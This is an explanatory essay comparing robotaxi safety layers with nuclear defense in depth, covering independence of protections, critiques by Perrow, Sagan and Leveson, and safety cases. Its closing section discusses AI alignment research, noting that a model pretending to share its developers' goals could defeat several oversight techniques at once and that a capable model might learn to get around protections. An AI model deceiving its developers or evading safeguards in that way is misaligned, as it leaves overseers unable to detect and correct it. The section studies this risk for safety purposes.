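A vehicle's protections match the nuclear levels only loosely. Weather limits and diverse sensing are mostly prevention, like the first level. Degradation detection and restricted driving resemble the second, and the backup stop resembles the third. Fleet and emergency response covers much of the fourth and fifth.

| Protection | What it should catch | What it shares with the protection before it | One case |
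|---|---|---|---|
| Weather limits | Fog, storms and floods that the vehicle can't handle | Nothing, because it comes first | An Atlanta vehicle reached floodwater before any official flood alert |
| Diverse sensing | Objects that one type of sensor misses | The vehicles' sensors, which also supply Waymo's fog map | Lidar picked up a pedestrian's feet under a bus in San Francisco |
| Degradation detection | Faulty, dirty or blinded sensors | The sensor data that it checks | Tesla's software warned late or not at all in crashes that NHTSA reviewed |
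| Restricted driving | Shorter sensing range or gaps in the view | The estimate of what the sensors have lost | A San Antonio vehicle slowed for floodwater but didn't stop |
| Backup stop | Losses too severe for driving on | The remaining sensors, and often the driving software | A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over |
| Fleet and emergency response | Stranded vehicles, and flaws common to the fleet | Whatever stopped the vehicles, such as a power cut | Waymo's remote staff and emergency hotline were both overloaded in San Francisco |

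The six rows are not six independent protections. Restricted driving usually begins only after the software has detected a problem, so it depends on detection. Suppose the software detects 90% of degraded sensors and slows the vehicle enough to prevent harm in 90% of those cases. The two steps together then prevent harm 81% of the time. Two independent protections that each prevented harm 90% of the time would together prevent it 99% of the time.

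*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes the same point about the barriers around a nuclear site. They can detect or delay an intruder, but someone has to respond. Adding barriers makes detection and delay more redundant, but it does not create the full set of levels that nuclear safety requires.

The IAEA also advises against relying on a safety system that was already needed earlier in the same accident. Pulling over often goes against this advice, because the vehicle does so after losing some of its sensors and has to find the shoulder with the rest. Braking in the lane with a separate low-level computer comes closer to an independent level of defense, but it leaves the vehicle in traffic.

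Even a stop in the lane can be affected by whatever caused the failure before it. Werling and colleagues describe a system that detects a steering failure and then brakes to a safe stop. A slippery road impairs the steering and also lengthens the stop. In another of their examples, a truck's length can make it hard to track, and the car's crash protection may work differently against a truck than against another car. Engineers can often keep hardware and software faults from spreading between parts. But Werling and colleagues think that measures such as using different types of sensor can reduce shared limits on performance but not entirely eliminate them.

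Most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restore equipment. But a driverless vehicle may have two seconds to respond, so people can seldom provide the next level of defense until it has stopped.

The IAEA states that having several levels of defense doesn't justify running a reactor without one of them. Degraded mode differs in that it allows a vehicle to do roughly that. Driving with a protection missing can be reasonable for a short trip to a depot, because stopping in traffic has its own risks, but it is much harder to justify for a full day of passenger service.

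A robotaxi company should assess all its vehicles in a city together as well as individually, because several hundred stranded at once can exhaust the remote staff on whom each vehicle's safety case relies. IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) similarly recommends that where several small reactors stand on one site, the whole site be assessed as well as each reactor, because one flood could disable more than one of them and they may share a control room.

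### The objection that protections add complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that we should expect accidents in some systems, however carefully people run them. Their parts can interact in ways nobody planned, and they are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on Three Mile Island, the US reactor whose core melted in 1979: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

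On this view, every added protection brings new interactions. Six parts have 15 possible pairs, and a seventh raises the number to 21. Most pairs never cause trouble, but engineers have to consider all of them.

Bloomfield and colleagues found such an interaction while testing a self-driving golf cart. The software sometimes measured an object at a safe distance as too close and sent a brake command. A single command brought the cart to a complete halt, because the cart couldn't accelerate again until it had stopped. Nobody had documented this behavior, and it hadn't appeared in a fully virtual simulation. The proposed remedy was to brake only after several commands in a row, which would also delay braking for a real obstacle.

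Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, raised a related problem in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argues that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Sagan proposed three ways in which this could happen, and each has an equivalent in vehicles:

- **Common-mode error.** An added guard may be a thief who helps defeat the others. In a vehicle, an added fault detector may stop a healthy car in fast traffic.
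- **Social shirking.** Each guard may rely on the others to stay alert. Engineers who work on the cameras may similarly tolerate misses that they expect the lidar to catch.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer may take more risks. If better sensors double a vehicle's range in fog from 20 to 40 meters, the company could raise its speed from 39 to 58 km/h and use up the whole safety gain.

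In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested these ideas by simulating a simplified security system and found support for two of the three. The simulation is weak evidence about vehicles, but overcompensation seems a real danger for a company under pressure to keep its service running.

Protections can also hide faults, as sensor fusion does when it masks a failing lidar.

The nuclear advisers accept much of this. The IAEA warns that defense in depth is no substitute for finding the root cause of each incident, and it considers incidents that could have affected more than one level particularly important. A robotaxi company can follow this advice by recording every time a later protection acts. If stops made by the backup system become more common but crashes don't, an earlier level is probably getting worse.

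The advisers also draw a more hopeful lesson from Three Mile Island than Perrow does. In their account, the accident showed the importance of human factors and led the industry to improve its procedures, training and use of operating experience.

### The objection that nothing has to fail

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, thinks adding backups often addresses the wrong problem. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Leveson told the trade magazine Control. Such accidents result from the system's design and how its parts interact. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first decide what must never happen, such as a vehicle entering deep water, then check that some part of the system has the information and authority to prevent it.

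*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) also criticizes earlier theories for confusing reliability with safety. A brake that works perfectly whenever the software commands it is reliable, but the vehicle is still unsafe if the software commands braking on an empty freeway.

Researchers who study "high reliability organizations" answer Perrow differently. They began by studying organizations that had avoided expected failures. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, these organizations relied on redundancy, technology and a culture that kept people alert to what they might be missing. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the researchers' conclusions are very useful for complex, high-risk systems.

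These positions make different predictions about the vehicle cases:

- Perrow's theory predicts trouble from combinations that nobody anticipated. The San Francisco power cut fits well, because a cautious rule for dark traffic lights combined with a limited staff to produce a long queue. But Waymo could change both the rule and the staffing, so the queue wasn't inevitable.
- Leveson's approach predicts that more sensors won't help if the software responds wrongly to what it has detected. The San Antonio flood and the school-bus recall fit this.
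- Defense in depth predicts the worst results where levels share a weakness. In the Cruise crash, the pullover relied on the same software that had failed to track the woman under the car.
- The high-reliability view predicts that companies that learn from small incidents will have fewer repeats. The record is mixed, since Waymo corrected the utility-pole problem in 16 days but took about two years over chains and gates.

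Leveson's approach explains the driverless recalls best, because many of them involved a wrong response to something the vehicle had detected. However, recalls are a biased sample, because nobody files a recall report when radar prevents a crash that would have happened with a camera alone. The small number of recalls for simple sensor failures may therefore be a sign that diverse sensing works well.

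Diverse systems still fail much less often on average than single ones, even when their failures are correlated, so the objections don't show that vehicles would be safer with fewer protections. Bloomfield and colleagues reasonably recommend weighing the benefits of diversity against the complexity it adds and the new openings it gives attackers.

### Arguing for independence in a safety case

A company's safety case should show that its protections are independent enough. UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, describes such a case for automated vehicles. As Waymo summarized it in 2020, the company states specific goals and gives arguments and evidence that the vehicle meets them. The aim is an "acceptably safe" vehicle, which allows some risk. The standard doesn't prescribe a design process, so a company has considerable freedom in how it argues its case.

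The nuclear industry is more specific. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to demonstrate defense in depth, generally in five levels that are as independent as practicable. IAEA's guide explains how to assess this, and the same steps would work for a vehicle:

1. Choose an event, such as slush covering the forward cameras.
2. List every part that each level would need in response.
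3. Look for shared parts, shared supplies and causes that could affect several levels.
4. Remove each dependency, or justify keeping it.
5. Check that the original event can't disable the later levels.

With slush, the third step might show that all the washers draw on one tank, and the fifth would show that the cameras needed for a pullover might be covered too. The company could then argue that radar and a stored map are enough to stop in the lane, and support this with track tests in which engineers cover the cameras and lidars while the vehicle is moving.

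Waymo's published approach has three layers: hardware, driving behavior and operations. These layers are areas of work, not successive levels of protection. Engineers analyze hazards, test the system in chosen scenarios and run large simulated deployments. Before a new deployment, Waymo reviews the results together with the risks of the location and intended use. A safety board of executives resolves the remaining issues.

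In the same 2020 paper, Waymo says it has fault responses matched to "any failure". Even that claim wouldn't cover the San Antonio flood, where the vehicle detected the water and no part is known to have broken.

Outsiders can read recall filings, some crash reports, parts of companies' answers to regulators, and the companies' own posts. These mostly show what happened after a protection had failed. They don't show how often Waymo's cameras and lidars miss the same object, how poor visibility must be before Waymo stops service, or whether its separate collision-avoidance systems use different sensors. So outsiders tend to learn that two levels of protection depend on the same thing only when one event defeats both.

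A company could give much better evidence without revealing its designs by publishing how often each level had to act and how often the next one then worked. Independent reviewers would help too, because engineers who check their own design are likely to repeat their assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend separating the team that tests machine-learning software from the team that develops it.

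### The same reasoning applied to other AI systems

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether protections for general-purpose AI also fail together. They consider seven alignment techniques (methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm) and seven conditions that could defeat them. They conclude that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one share almost all their weaknesses. For example, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals could defeat all three. Two other techniques, having AI systems debate in front of a human judge and adjusting a model's internal representations, complement each other better. These conclusions are theoretical judgments, not measured failure rates, and the paper's table and text are inconsistent about one technique.

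Vehicles and AI models raise the same basic question, which is what conditions would defeat two protections at once, but it is harder to answer for AI models. Engineers can predict from physics that fog will weaken lidar far more than radar, and they can measure the difference before a vehicle carries passengers. Several protections applied to one AI model may all depend on the same training data and on how that model generalizes, and engineers have no comparable theory for predicting when they will fail together. Vehicles can have part of this problem too, because a single neural network may interpret the data from all their sensors. Unlike fog, a capable AI model might also learn to get around a protection.
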